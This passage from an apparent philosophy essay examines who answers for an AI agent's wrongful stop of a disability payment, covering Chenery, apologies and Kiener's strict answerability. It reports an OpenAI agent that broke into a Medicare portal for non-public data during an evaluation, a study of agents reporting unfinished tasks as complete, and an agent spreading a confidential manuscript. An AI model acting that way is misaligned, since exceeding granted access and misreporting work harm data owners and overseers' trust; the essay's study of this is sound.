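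Version A is more like a camera that misreads a number plate. Ana needs someone to check the record and pay her. Taxquet's case suggests that she also needs to know which record to challenge. If she has both, it is hard to see why a human had to do the original reading.

A slightly different rule might end a payment after an absence "without good reason". Ana missed two appointments because she was looking after her sick sister. Unlike a lottery, the agent weighs her reason, and decides it was not good enough. The rule-setter can explain why the office wants good reasons, but he may never have thought about sick sisters, so he can't defend this particular judgement as his own. The agent is also not a fellow citizen, who could lose a payment because of a sick sister too.

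The legal scholar Aziz Huq asks why it should matter when a human becomes involved. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), he finds every justification for a right to a human decision inadequate and would prefer a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. He notes that people design every automated decision system, so a right to a human decision means something only if it requires human judgement after the machine has processed the person's case. The comparison with speeding partly answers his question. Human work done beforehand is enough when it has already settled the case, as a speed limit does. When a rule leaves the result open, the people who wrote it have not yet judged the person, and an agent that decides the result makes a judgement that no human has made.

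The replies about lotteries and fixed rules therefore succeed, but they narrow the decider reading, which no longer covers decisions that judge nobody or decisions that an earlier rule has settled. The jury example leads to a more important loss: since a juror need never answer the defendant, the reading no longer guarantees that Ana may question the decider. It can only require that whoever weighs her reasons can recognise them as a claim, and perhaps that this person lives under the same rules.

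A defender can still hold that the office owed Ana this when it judged her reason for missing the appointments. She could fairly complain that nobody able to care about her sister's illness had considered it before her income stopped. A reviewer who considered it afresh and could restore the payment would meet most of that complaint, but Ana would have to know she could ask for a review, and she might spend a month without money first.

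## Which demands can be met by someone who did not decide

A reviewer who did not stop Ana's payment can help her by restoring it, but Ana may also want whoever made the mistake to admit it, which the reviewer can't do. Ana has six demands: an account of what happened, the reasons for it, a hearing that can change the result, acceptance of blame, an apology, and someone to forgive. To meet one of them, a person may need to know about the case, have power over the result, have been at fault, or own the act. A person owns an act here if they did it or if others did it in their name.

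People have long answered for decisions they did not make. Parents apologise for their children, new officials defend what their predecessors did, ministers face questions about their departments, and heads of state express sorrow for wrongs that nobody alive committed. These cases involve no machine, so they help separate what Ana loses because an agent decided from what anyone loses when someone other than the decider replies.

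### An account of what happened

Explaining what happened takes only knowledge and honesty. A father who saw his son's ball break a window can tell the neighbour how it happened as well as the boy can. A new official can read the file her predecessor left. Ana's reviewer can read the agent's log, and so can the representative if the office allows it.

In parliamentary systems such as New Zealand's, the convention of ministerial responsibility makes a minister answerable to Parliament for what the department does, including things the minister knew nothing about. Members therefore know whom to ask, but even a minister may not have the facts, as Louise Upston's changing answers about the wrongly stopped benefits showed.

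The signer knows little about Ana's case, but he can tell her how he came to sign. Although the log may show when he clicked the button, only he can say whether he opened the file and whether he felt free to refuse. The rule-setter can tell Ana how he instructed the agent to handle absences, but he needs the log to tell her how it handled hers.

### The reasons that stopped the payment, and reasons found later

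"Why did you stop my payment?" can be answered honestly with either the reason that motivated the decision or a reason that justifies it. Suppose a manager rejects a job applicant because he dislikes her accent, and then discovers that she lacks a required certificate. Philosophers call his dislike a motivating reason and the missing certificate a justifying one. A letter that mentioned only the certificate would be true but would mislead her about why he rejected her.

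Tasioulas objected to reasons of this kind, and Ana could receive them too. Suppose the agent stops her payment because it misreads her hospital stay, and the representative, opening the file after she complains, notices that her savings are above the limit. He could write, "We stopped your payment because of your savings," but that would be false. He could instead write that the office stopped her payment by mistake, has since found her savings to be above the limit, and will therefore not restart the payment. The second letter may leave Ana no better off, but she would know that the office can misread hospital records. She could warn other people, and she could dispute the savings figure as a claim that nobody had put to her before.

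American courts have a rule for situations like this, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Commission had to approve plans for reorganising the holding companies that controlled water, gas and electricity suppliers. While it was considering plans for one company, the managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares through brokers. The final plan would have turned those shares into stock in the new company. By the dissent's figures, the managers had paid about $328,000 for stock with a future book value of about $1.16 million. The Commission found no fraud, but it made them give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4 per cent interest.

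The Commission explained that it was only applying principles courts had already laid down for trustees. This was a mistake, because the courts had never forbidden managers to trade in their company's shares merely because they were managers. Before the Supreme Court, the Commission made the better argument that managers largely control the timing of a reorganisation and that it had studied such reorganisations at length. The Court agreed that Congress had given the Commission broad powers to protect investors. But the Commission had not used this argument when it made the order, so the Court held that its action must be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done" and sent the case back.

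Courts are not always so strict. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that they regularly uphold statutes for reasons Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason. Sending such a case back would waste everyone's time when the appeal court can supply the correct legal ground itself. *Chenery* was different because Congress had given the Commission the authority to judge what was fair to investors. If the Commission had not made that judgment, no court could make it instead.

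Justice Hugo Black, who dissented with two colleagues, predicted that the Commission would simply reword its decision. He was right about the outcome. According to the later appeal judgment in *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, the Commission took no new evidence at the rehearing and reaffirmed its order in 1945. The appeal court ruled against the Commission again, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1947, in an opinion by Frank Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent four years earlier. The managers may have gained little, but the Commission had to reconsider the case and take responsibility for its order, which its lawyers could not do on its behalf, and it could have changed its mind.

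An official who explains an agent's decision afterwards is often in the position of those lawyers. If the log records the hospital stay as the ground, he can report that ground or send the case to someone with the authority to review it. Mentioning savings in a letter doesn't make them the ground for the stop. The reviewer can make a new decision based on savings, provided she tells Ana that she has done so. Ana then has a decision with its own date and a person who can defend it.

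*Chenery* concerns the division of power between courts and agencies, so it cannot settle what respect for Ana requires. The Court also looked at the reasons on the record, not the commissioners' private thoughts. A faithful log might therefore supply the ground even if no official had thought of it. Whether the office has then made the decision depends on legal tests of human involvement. The narrower moral point is that a good reason that played no part in stopping Ana's payment can't show her that the office treated her properly at the time.

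Someone who did not make the original decision can still have her own reasons to give. Once the reviewer has read the file and left the payment stopped, it stays stopped partly because of her. She can therefore answer, in Kiener's sense, for refusing to restart the payment, but not for the agent stopping it. Likewise, a new official may have only two lines in the file about why her predecessor refused a claim, but she can explain why she will not reopen it.

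The rule-setter can explain what good he saw in the rules he chose. In version B this may be most of what Ana wants, unless lawmakers chose the savings limit. In that case they or the minister must defend it, and the rule-setter can explain only why he told the agent to apply it without exceptions. The signer can offer the least, since he can explain only why he approves files he hasn't read. His reason might be that the office allows him thirty seconds for each.

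### Whether Ana has a right to an explanation

In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge describe a couple who both applied for the Apple Card in 2019. David Heinemeier Hansson received a credit limit twenty times higher than his wife Jamie's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. When they complained, a customer service representative blamed the algorithm. The representative's job was to answer customers, but he or she apparently didn't know enough to do it.

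Kim and Routledge defend a moral right to an explanation, whatever the law says, based on consent. A company normally needs people's informed consent to process their personal data. But a system that learns from data may use it in ways nobody can describe in advance and make errors nobody could have foreseen, so consent limited to what the company could explain beforehand would cover very little. Kim and Routledge therefore think that a company asking for consent is also inviting people to trust it about what it can't yet tell them. People can reasonably accept that invitation only if the company is ready to account for itself when something goes wrong. So the request for consent commits the company to explaining later, much as saying "I promise" commits the speaker.

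They distinguish two rights that follow from this. People whom the system has harmed or wronged can demand to know how it works and why it produced their result. People who have suffered no harm can ask how the company has been using their data, so they can decide whether to keep trusting it. The second right matters because a right limited to people who could already show a wrong would often come too late. Jamie Hansson, for example, could not tell whether the system had discriminated against her until someone explained the limit.

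The company owes the explanation, so an employee who had no part in the decision can give it if they know enough. This fits the answerer reading. Kim and Routledge's argument helps Ana less, because they accept that the right to an explanation loses much of its basis where a decision-maker doesn't need consent. A benefits office usually acts under a law, and a claimant who needs the money is hardly free to refuse its terms. The argument about trust may still partly apply, since the office asks claimants for their bank statements and they rely on it to read them correctly. But Ana's claim seems stronger on Darwall's theory, because the office itself makes demands of her.

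### A hearing that can change the result

For this, Ana needs someone who can change the result and will let her arguments affect whether they do. That person need not have been at fault or have made the original decision. Someone who didn't make it may be better, because people tend to defend their own decisions.

The reviewer has power over Ana's case, which is what matters in version A. In version B, the reviewer can only check whether Ana's savings are above the limit, so an office could have an excellent review system and still give her nobody who could act on her actual objection. The rule-setter may be able to change how the agent applies the limit, and a minister may be able to persuade Parliament to raise it. The signer could have stopped the agent, but he can do nothing after signing unless the office lets him reopen cases. The representative can only pass on Ana's objection.

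The Securities and Exchange Commission reheard the *Chenery* case and confirmed its order without new evidence. This doesn't prove that the commissioners had closed their minds, because the Supreme Court had rejected their reasoning, not the result. Ana would have the same difficulty judging whether her reviewer had an open mind. It would help if the office published how often its reviews change the outcome, although a low figure could mean either that the agent rarely makes mistakes or that reviewers don't often examine its decisions.

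A review on request also reaches only the people who ask for it, unlike a decision. If the agent wrongly stops 20 payments and 5 of those people ask for a review, even a perfect reviewer will correct only 5 mistakes. An official who decided every case would at least have had the other 15 files in front of her. So someone who did not decide can completely meet the demand for a hearing, but only for people who make it.

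### Accepting blame

Nobody can accept blame for what someone else did wrong. A father who says "Blame me" after his son breaks a neighbour's window may be admitting that he should have been watching. If he had no reason to watch, his offer is generous, but the neighbour ought to decline it. Even if a new official sincerely says that her predecessor behaved badly, the wrongdoing is still his.

Ministers often say they take responsibility. They may mean that they will answer questions, put things right or resign, all of which they can do without having been at fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology* similarly separates collective responsibility from collective guilt. A government that did nothing wrong can take responsibility for an earlier injustice by acknowledging it, compensating the victims and promising it will not happen again. Ana might be content with this kind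 of responsibility. But if she wants to blame someone, a minister who could not have prevented the mistake is the wrong person. Kiener's idea that someone can owe an answer without being at fault would not help her here, since she would get a reply but no one she could fittingly blame.

However, several parties can properly be blamed, each for a different thing. The signer can accept blame for approving a file he never opened. If the office gave him thirty seconds per file, some of the blame should go to whoever set that pace, or he becomes the "moral crumple zone" that Yeung describes. The rule-setter can accept blame for never asking what the agent would do with a hospital stay. The reviewer has no blame to accept unless she handles the review badly. The representative can admit on the office's behalf that it was at fault.

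Nick Smith (2013) warns in *Just Apologies* that individual wrongdoers can hide their own blame behind a collective apology. The admission "The office accepts that it made a mistake" might be true, but the rule-setter might still never have to think about what he overlooked.

### Apologising for someone else

In *I Was Wrong* (2008), Nick Smith describes an ideal for apologies between individuals, the categorical apology, which he considers the most robust and painstaking kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his twelve conditions, which include agreement on the facts, acceptance of blame, sincere intentions, and reform and redress afterwards. The offender must also name each harm separately. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, an apology that leaves the harms vague is likely to be incomplete.

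Another condition is standing, meaning that only those who were causally responsible for the offence can apologise for it. On this test, a parent, a new official, a minister or a head of state cannot apologise for a wrong they did not contribute to. But Nick Smith is less interested in whether something "is or is not" an apology than in how much meaning it carries. The representative could establish the facts, name the unpaid rent and the weeks of worry, say that the office should never have treated illness as absence, and arrange payment of the arrears. This would carry much more meaning than a recorded message, but less than what the rule-setter could offer, because she would not be apologising for something she did.

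Wringe is more permissive about standing. In *Who Are "We" to Apologize?* (2024), he suggests that one person can sometimes apologise for another if they have a close relationship and something prevents the wrongdoer from apologising. The most convincing cases involve a wrongdoer whose agency is impaired. A mother can apologise for her toddler, who doesn't yet understand what he did, but her apology for a grown-up son would seem odd unless he were seriously ill.

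An office can't apologise on behalf of its AI agent as a parent does for a toddler, even though it controls the agent and the agent can't properly apologise. According to *Acting on Behalf of Another*, the standing to act on another's behalf derives from that other's own claims, duties or powers. A parent can apologise for a toddler because the toddler is growing into someone with duties to his neighbours. If the agent owes Ana nothing, it has no duty to apologise that the office could take over. The office can apologise only for what it did itself, including putting an untested agent in charge of people's incomes. That apology is also better for Ana, because it doesn't put the blame on the software.

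Organisations sometimes apologise for their own acts through people who had little or no part in them. In June 2024 David Calhoun, then head of the aircraft manufacturer Boeing, apologised at a US congressional hearing to the families of people killed in crashes of its planes. Cohen (2024), in *Rights and Duties of Apology*, argues that Boeing itself was apologising, because its norms empowered Calhoun to speak for it. He leaves open whether the apology succeeded.

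Companies don't obviously feel remorse, and Wringe thinks this matters because we judge an apology's sincerity partly by the emotions behind it. Cohen replies that a company's remorse consists in the feelings of people in its various roles, so Calhoun's apparent remorse was at least part of Boeing's. Other facts could cancel it, for example if most shareholders didn't care about safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a simpler approach of judging a collective apology's sincerity by what the group does next. This seems the better test for Ana, since she can't find out what the staff feel but can find out whether the office has paid her arrears and checked how the agent reads hospital records.

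According to Holder (2017), in *Whose Wrong Is It Anyway?*, an official apology must also come from someone who is well placed to speak for the public concerned and is clearly speaking as an official, or it fails. The representative meets both conditions if the office has authorised the apology. The reviewer does too, if her job includes apologising for the decisions she reverses. The signer can apologise for not reading the file, and the rule-setter for forgetting about hospitals, but neither can speak for the office just because they work there.

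New Zealand's ministry had the standing to apologise for its backlog, but it did not know how many people the backlog had affected, so it can hardly have named what each of them had suffered. An office that uses an agent on thousands of cases could easily end up making the same kind of apology.

People can have standing to apologise for old wrongs they did not commit. Queen Elizabeth II expressed sorrow for Britain's treatment of Māori communities in New Zealand, although she had not committed the wrongs and the original victims were dead. One objection is that many people living in such countries owe their existence to the injustice, so they can't sincerely regret it. Defenders answer that states and other institutions outlast their members, and that a legitimate representative can speak for an institution without sharing any guilt. Ana's office could therefore apologise even after everyone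 who worked on the agent had left. But while those people still work there, an apology from the office alone gives her less than she could have had.

### Someone to forgive

Nobody has a right to be forgiven, however well they apologise. Ana can forgive the signer for his carelessness or the rule-setter for his oversight. She has nothing to forgive the reviewer for unless the reviewer also treats her badly, and the representative has not personally done anything for her to forgive.

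Cohen complicates Darwall's example of the wrongdoer who confides his regret only to a diary. Suppose the victim reads the diary, the wrongdoer finds out, and she learns that he knows. Cohen thinks this does much of what an ordinary apology does. Ana might obtain an e-mail in which the rule-setter tells a colleague that he is ashamed of having forgotten about people in hospital. She could reasonably forgive him after reading it, even if they never spoke and someone else answered her letter.

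It is less clear whether anything is left to resent after forgiving everyone who contributed. Wringe imagines a woman whose neighbours all ignore an attack on her. She forgives each of them for their part, but he thinks she might still rationally resent what they failed to do together. Cohen disagrees. He imagines someone hiring four musicians who don't know each other to play as a string quartet. If none of them turns up, each can apologise for his own absence, but Cohen sees no further omission by a quartet that never existed.

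Unlike a group of strangers, a benefits office is organised. Perhaps the rule-setter assumed that the testers would try hospital records, and the testers assumed that he would have told them to. Each made a small, forgivable mistake, and the office had no procedure for catching it. Cohen's objection concerns unorganised groups, so even he could accept that this office, as a body, failed Ana. Whether she could forgive the office depends on the same dispute about corporate remorse. If she could, the representative would be the person to tell.

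### When an AI system writes the human's reply

The official who answers Ana may use a language model to write the letter. Battisti discusses a more intimate case in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI* (2025). After quarrelling with Kia, Jamie pastes their messages into ChatGPT, checks its replies and sends them. The replies say exactly what Jamie means, but in better words, and the quarrel ends. Battisti thinks Jamie has still done wrong. Secrecy doesn't fully explain the wrong, since Kia might object even if Jamie had admitted using ChatGPT. Laziness doesn't explain it either, because some people apologise well with little effort. Nor does indifference, because someone might use ChatGPT out of fear of saying the wrong thing to a person they love.

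Battisti distinguishes duties that concern only the result from duties that require a particular person to do something themselves. If he has promised to mow the lawn, he can pay a gardener to do it, but if his partner's sister has died, he can't pay a psychologist to console his partner for him. He thinks apologising to a partner is like consoling her. The apology must come from the person's own thinking and feeling, and it must fit the character the partner knows.

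Ana doesn't know the officials, so the requirement about character applies less to her than the requirement that they do their own thinking. An account of what happened only has to be accurate, so it doesn't matter who writes it. The same is partly true of reasons. Suppose the reviewer reads the file, decides to leave the payment stopped, and has a model put her reasons into clear English. Ana loses nothing. Now suppose the reviewer asks the model for a letter upholding the stop and sends it after a quick look. The reviewer has then only signed the decision, though the two letters might be identical. Ana could perhaps tell them apart by telephoning and asking a question that the letter didn't cover.

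The second reviewer also raises the problem in *Chenery* again. A language model can search a file for grounds that would support a stop and write them up persuasively in seconds, even if none of them played a part in the decision. An office that wants to avoid this should give the model the logged ground and tell it to add nothing.

When the office apologises as an institution, a draft by a model seems no worse than one by a press officer, as long as someone with authority means it and the office does what it promises. But a rule-setter who apologises personally may never understand what he did wrong if he lets the model work it out for him. Battisti's objection applies to him fairly well, even though he and Ana are strangers. He could still use AI to find every hospital stay that the agent had misread, which would help him understand what he was apologising for.

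*Beyond Bullshit*, a paper about chatbots, uses the term "rote apology" for the recorded message that apologises to callers for keeping them waiting. A letter that an office sends automatically to everyone who complains would also be a rote apology, however moving it was. Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, considers the objection that apologising robots lead people to hold the wrong party responsible. If the agent signs the letter, Ana may blame the agent, and if an official signs a letter that nobody at the office has thought about, she will credit him with concern he never had.

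### The four answerers compared

The table assumes a version A with an accurate log that the reviewer and the representative can access. In version B, if the savings limit is fair, the last three rows are empty because nobody has done anything wrong.

| Demand | Signer | Reviewer | Rule-setter | Representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An account of what happened | Only of how he came to sign | Yes, from the log | Only of the agent's instructions | Yes, from the log |
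| Reasons | Only for signing | Reports the agent's ground; has her own for upholding or reversing the stop | For the rules he chose | Reports the agent's ground |
| A hearing that can change the result | No, his power ended when he signed | Yes, over the case | Over the rules he controls | No, can only pass it on |
| Acceptance of blame | For approving a file he had not read | Only for a bad review | For what he overlooked | In the office's name |
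| Apology | For his own part | For the office, if authorised | For his own part | For the office, if authorised |
| Someone to forgive | Yes, for his carelessness | No, unless her review wrongs Ana | Yes, for his oversight | Not personally; perhaps the office |

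## Being answerable without being at fault

Version A could happen even if everyone at the office had done their job. Suppose the office tested the agent on thousands of old files, many from people who had been in hospital, and the agent read all of them correctly. Then the hospital changed its record format overnight without telling anyone, and the next morning the agent misread Ana's stay. The rule-setter has no mistake to admit. The office still owes Ana her arrears, but it is hard to see why any particular person there would owe her anything.

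Kiener thinks some of them would owe Ana an answer. If he is right, the answerer reading becomes much more attractive, because the rule-setter would be giving her a reply he himself owed, not merely standing in for a machine.

### The lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. He used the example to explain what he called agent-regret, a sorrow that includes the wish that one's own actions had not contributed to what happened. Kiener uses the same example to ask about responsibility, assuming that the driver was not negligent and could not have foreseen the accident.

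According to Kiener, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation beforehand to guard against harm of that kind. The driver meets both conditions, since he caused the death and anyone who drives a lorry has to guard against hitting people. He is answerable even if he did not neglect this obligation. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, borrowing "strict" from the law, where it means that responsibility does not depend on fault. But unlike a defendant under strict liability, a driver who can show that he took care has a good answer, which protects him from blame.

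If the child's parents ask, the driver should tell them what happened as he saw it, explain the care he took and acknowledge his part in it. Kiener thinks a sentence or two may be enough. He adds that parents who already know the driver was careful are still entitled to hear it from him. Ana could likewise have the agent's complete log and still reasonably want to hear from the person who wrote its instructions.

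### What an unmet reason still requires

Kiener's argument starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that when someone fails to act on a reason, even justifiably, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today, but could not, should take them tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way, or at least apologise. Kiener thinks that anyone who sees himself as a rational and moral agent has to accept this, because such a person cannot simply dismiss the reasons that apply to him.

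The driver is a harder case, because he did everything his obligation required and so seems to have nothing left to make up for. Kiener replies that the purpose of the driver's precautions still went unmet, because he took them to prevent anyone from getting hurt and somebody got hurt anyway.

Kiener works out the next best thing by asking what the driver must not do, which is to say that the child was unlucky and that the accident has nothing to do with him. The philosopher Susan Wolf calls this response "appalling". It would injure the parents a second time by showing that he thinks their child's death is no concern of his. Answering them avoids this insult. It also gives the parents, who have suffered nearly all of the harm, the upper hand in one respect, since they may demand a reply and he must give one.

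Kiener offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, not as something he has proved, so it has to beat the alternatives. Ordinary compassion explains why we would think badly of a passer-by who shrugged at the accident, but it doesn't explain why the driver's shrug seems worse. The philosopher David Enoch has a better alternative, on which the driver is not responsible immediately after the accident but can make himself responsible by an act of will, and ought to. Refusing to do so could be appalling too, so Wolf's reaction does not settle whether Kiener or Enoch is right. The difference may not matter to the parents, since on both views the driver ought to face them. It matters more in an office, where each person can wait for someone else to take responsibility.

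### Shoemaker's objection

Shoemaker holds that the driver is not answerable for the death. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm only if it reflects her judgment. It does so if she still endorses her reasons for what she did, or if it would make sense for her to look back and change how she makes such decisions. The driver endorses no reason for hitting the child, and he has nothing to change in how he makes decisions.

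Baum and colleagues discuss a further objection of Shoemaker's. He argues that to be answerable for what we do, we need access to the reasons against doing it, which requires both the ability and the opportunity to respond to those reasons in the situation. If nothing warned the driver, he had no such opportunity.

Kiener agrees that answerability requires an opportunity to respond to reasons, but thinks the driver had one earlier. When the driver checked his brakes that morning, he was already responding to the reasons against running anyone over. On this view, anyone with an obligation to guard against a harm has had a chance to respond to the reasons against it, even if the harm came without warning.

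Shoemaker could say that this makes the driver answerable for his precautions, but not for the death. Kiener's best response is probably that the parents are asking about the death, and that the driver's account of his precautions is the only answer he can give them. That seems to fit what the parents want. But it makes strict answerability odd, because the driver answers for the death although he can explain only his own conduct. With an AI agent, the harm can be much further removed from the conduct of the person who answers for it.

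### Carol and Dan

Kiener next replaces the lorry with a self-driving car. Carol is the engineer who led the development of its software, and Dan owns the car. Kiener describes several crashes in which neither of them is at fault.

In one crash, an anomaly in Carol's software and an unlucky combination of Dan's settings occur together, and either alone would have made the car speed up. Kiener holds both of them fully answerable. He follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who denies that each person's responsibility shrinks when more people share it, so Carol's part in causing the crash does not excuse Dan. In another version, Dan's settings cause the crash, but a fault in Carol's backup system would have caused it if they had not. Only Dan is answerable in this version, because the fault in her system played no part in the crash.

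Kiener thinks a third kind of crash is the most common with AI. Carol's software speeds up when the road looks clear, but occasionally mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well on wet surfaces. Neither the software's mistake nor the tyres would cause an accident alone, but together they make the car skid. Kiener holds Carol and Dan answerable for the whole crash. Each of them partly caused the whole event, rather than causing one part of it.

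Whether being only a partial cause makes someone less responsible depends on what causation is. If it means transferring energy, as some philosophers think, Carol and Dan each contributed less to the crash in the fog than they would have to a crash they caused alone. If it means making a difference, they each contributed more, because the car would not have skidded without both of them. Kiener doesn't need to settle this, since he thinks a person either is answerable or isn't. The degree of responsibility may still affect how strong the duty to reply is and who should be asked first.

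Real systems involve many more people. Kiener lists engineers, testers, compliance officers, users, interface designers, safety consultants and executives. He assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI has a general obligation to guard against its normal risks, in addition to the duties of their job. Anyone who contributed to the harm, however slightly, is then answerable for it. He concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, not a gap.

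That assumption about obligations limits who owes Ana an answer. The clerk who changed the hospital's record format also helped to cause her loss, but he owes her an answer only if he had an obligation to guard against people losing their benefits. Kiener doesn't explain how broadly to describe a "type" of harm. An engineer who helped to train the language model inside the agent surely had a duty to guard against serious errors, but hardly one to guard against misread hospital dates at a benefits office she had never heard of. Under the broad description, Ana could demand answers from hundreds of strangers.

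### Answering for instructions given in advance

Baum and colleagues apply strict answerability to AI agents. In another example, the professor's agent sends an unpublished manuscript to about half a dozen people, each time for a sensible reason, and the confidential work circulates far more widely than she would have allowed. She saw none of these messages. Asking whether she foresaw or controlled each one would be pointless, because she used the agent so that she would not have to.

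Baum and colleagues ask instead whether her instructions protected what someone in her position has to protect, including confidentiality and the supervision of her students, and whether she inspected the agent's work and revised the instructions often enough for the risks involved. They argue that she meets her obligation to guard against harm by doing these things conscientiously. If the agent harms someone anyway, she remains answerable because she had the chance to take precautions beforehand.

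A student whom the agent turned away can demand a reply even if the professor can't reconstruct why it declined the meeting. The professor can offer a justification or an excuse, but she can also say that her role did not require her to guard against this harm, or that the agent did not cause it. If none of these replies is true, she can acknowledge what happened or apologise.

Baum and colleagues distinguish four situations, which would look roughly like this in Ana's case:

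- The rule-setter wrote reasonable instructions and inspected the agent's work, but the hospital changed its record format overnight. He is answerable without being at fault.
- The rule-setter wrote careless instructions, or did not read the logs. He is answerable, and he is also open to blame unless he has an excuse.
- The rule-setter wrote good instructions, but the software did not follow them. The company that supplied it has to answer.
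- Several agents, or several people in charge of them, produced the harm together. Baum and colleagues leave this situation to later work.

The rule-setter and the supplier can both be answerable for stopping Ana's payment, and in that case each is answerable for all of it.

This theory covers one person in charge of one or more agents, as the professor is. Baum and colleagues say that it does not extend, without further work, to an institution in charge of agents, so it does not directly cover the benefits office in Ana's case. There, lawmakers may have written the savings limit, and a manager may have decided how much time the rule-setter had to inspect the logs. Baum and colleagues accept that employers and regulators can dictate part of the instructions. They also admit that documented instructions and regular inspections can make an organisation appear to control its agent while changing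 nothing.

Their own assessment of current technology makes the faultless case less common than it first seems. They cite a study that tested deployed agents and found eleven ways they failed, including reporting unfinished tasks as complete. They think current systems probably do not allow the kind of oversight they describe, and that organisations should wait to deploy high-risk agents if those agents need it. If they are right, an office that lets an agent stop disability payments today may be at fault for using it at all, however good its instructions are, and Ana would have an ordinary reason to blame someone.

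### Whether the rule-setter answers for Ana's decision

Suppose Ana asks the rule-setter why he counted her hospital stay as an absence. He could say that he didn't, because he told the agent to end payments after two weeks of unexplained absence and tested it on hospital records, but then the format changed. This is a real answer, and it resembles the lorry driver's. But the driver was at the wheel and can tell the parents what he saw. The rule-setter had never heard of Ana until she complained, and he could send the same reply to everyone whose hospital stay the agent misread.

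If Kiener's argument works, the rule-setter owes his answer to Ana in particular, and not just to the public, because she is the person he helped to harm. But this is still what Tasioulas calls distal answerability, because the rule-setter is explaining what he did before anyone had considered her case.

Little is missing in version A, since nobody would want to defend a misread date. More is missing when the agent decides that looking after a sick sister doesn't excuse two missed appointments, because the rule-setter can't defend that judgment as his own. He could consider the question now and tell Ana what he thinks, but this would be a new judgment, made after her payment had stopped. If he disagreed with the agent, he should restore the payment.

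Baum and colleagues are right that Ana is still owed a reply even if the rule-setter cannot reconstruct the agent's reasons. Under strict answerability, the rule-setter owes her an answer even though he did not make the judgment she objects to. But his reply would be worth less to her than one from someone who had weighed her reason and could defend the result.

### When the refusal is correct

In version B, Ana's savings really are above the limit. She still loses the money she lives on, which is a harm in the ordinary sense, and the rule-setter helped cause it. But he had no obligation to guard against the office ending payments to people above the limit, because the rules require it to. Kiener's condition therefore does not show that he owes Ana an answer.

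It doesn't show that he owes her nothing either, because Kiener claims only that his condition is sufficient, and people can be answerable on other grounds. The savings limit reflects its makers' judgment about who should receive help, so on Smith's definition Ana can ask them to justify it without relying on strict answerability.

Strict answerability might still apply to how the office stopped the payment. An office that pays disabled people probably has a duty to guard against leaving them suddenly without money for rent, even if they no longer qualify. If the agent ended Ana's payment without notice, the rule-setter could owe her an answer for that, even though stopping it was correct.

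### Many people who owe a reply

Kiener recognises that when many people are responsible, it is impractical to hold all of them answerable, but arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. If 12 people contributed to the agent's design and use, and it wrongly stopped 20 payments, they would have 240 replies to give. Ana probably couldn't even find out their names. If she wrote to the rule-setter, he could refer her to the supplier, who would indeed owe her an answer too. Given Zimmerman's point about the pie, the supplier's obligation does not excuse the rule-setter, but it does give him a plausible way to avoid answering her.

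Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, argues that certain people can take responsibility for harm that AI has caused simply by declaring that they do, much as people can give permission simply by consenting. He rejects Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that a military commander can and must agree in advance to be liable to blame and punishment for any harm that autonomous weapons under her command cause. Kiener thinks people can instead make themselves answerable, even after the harm has happened. This is easier to accept, because a person can answer for a harm without pretending to be guilty of it.

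Kiener's later article on abundance gives him a reply to the objection that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. The volunteer was already answerable, along with many others, and by stepping forward she permits people to direct their demands to her, so they do her no injustice by singling her out. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, draws on the law about states waiving their immunity, which offers a useful comparison because a waiver allows a court to hear a claim against the state without creating the debt.

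But someone has to step forward, and people who risk a reprimand may prefer not to. A manager might also press the signer to volunteer, and permission given under pressure would not make it fair to single him out. An office could avoid both problems by deciding in advance who will reply and giving her time and access to the log. Baum and colleagues similarly regard the order in which answerable people should reply as a problem of governance. However, if the office names someone who had no part in building or instructing the agent, she is only a representative. Strict answerability benefits Ana only if the person who replies contributed to what happened to her.

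Kiener also suggests that if people reliably answered for harms in this way, blame might no longer be needed unless their answers revealed a fault. This is plausible for the version of Ana's case in which the hospital changed its format overnight, because she would have nobody to blame. But the principle is risky for an office to adopt, because after offering Ana a sympathetic conversation, the office may be less eager to find out whether anyone was careless.

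### OpenAI before an Australian parliamentary committee

In October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had to answer to a parliament for what its AI agent had done. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that OpenAI had asked the agent, in an internal training and evaluation environment, to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government emails and text messages, reports that on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

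OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened any patient's records. The intrusion was not a decision about a person, so nobody was in Ana's position. The agency that runs the portal and the public it serves had the best claim to an answer.

For almost three months they did not know there was anything to ask about. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the intrusion by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, when they emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first noticed the email the following afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

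Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear at the hearing in Sydney on 6 October, and the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon began by apologising and said that OpenAI should have handled its responsibilities better, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Asked why OpenAI had not contacted ministers directly, he replied that people had thought of it as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, and he accepted that this was not good enough, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian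 government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

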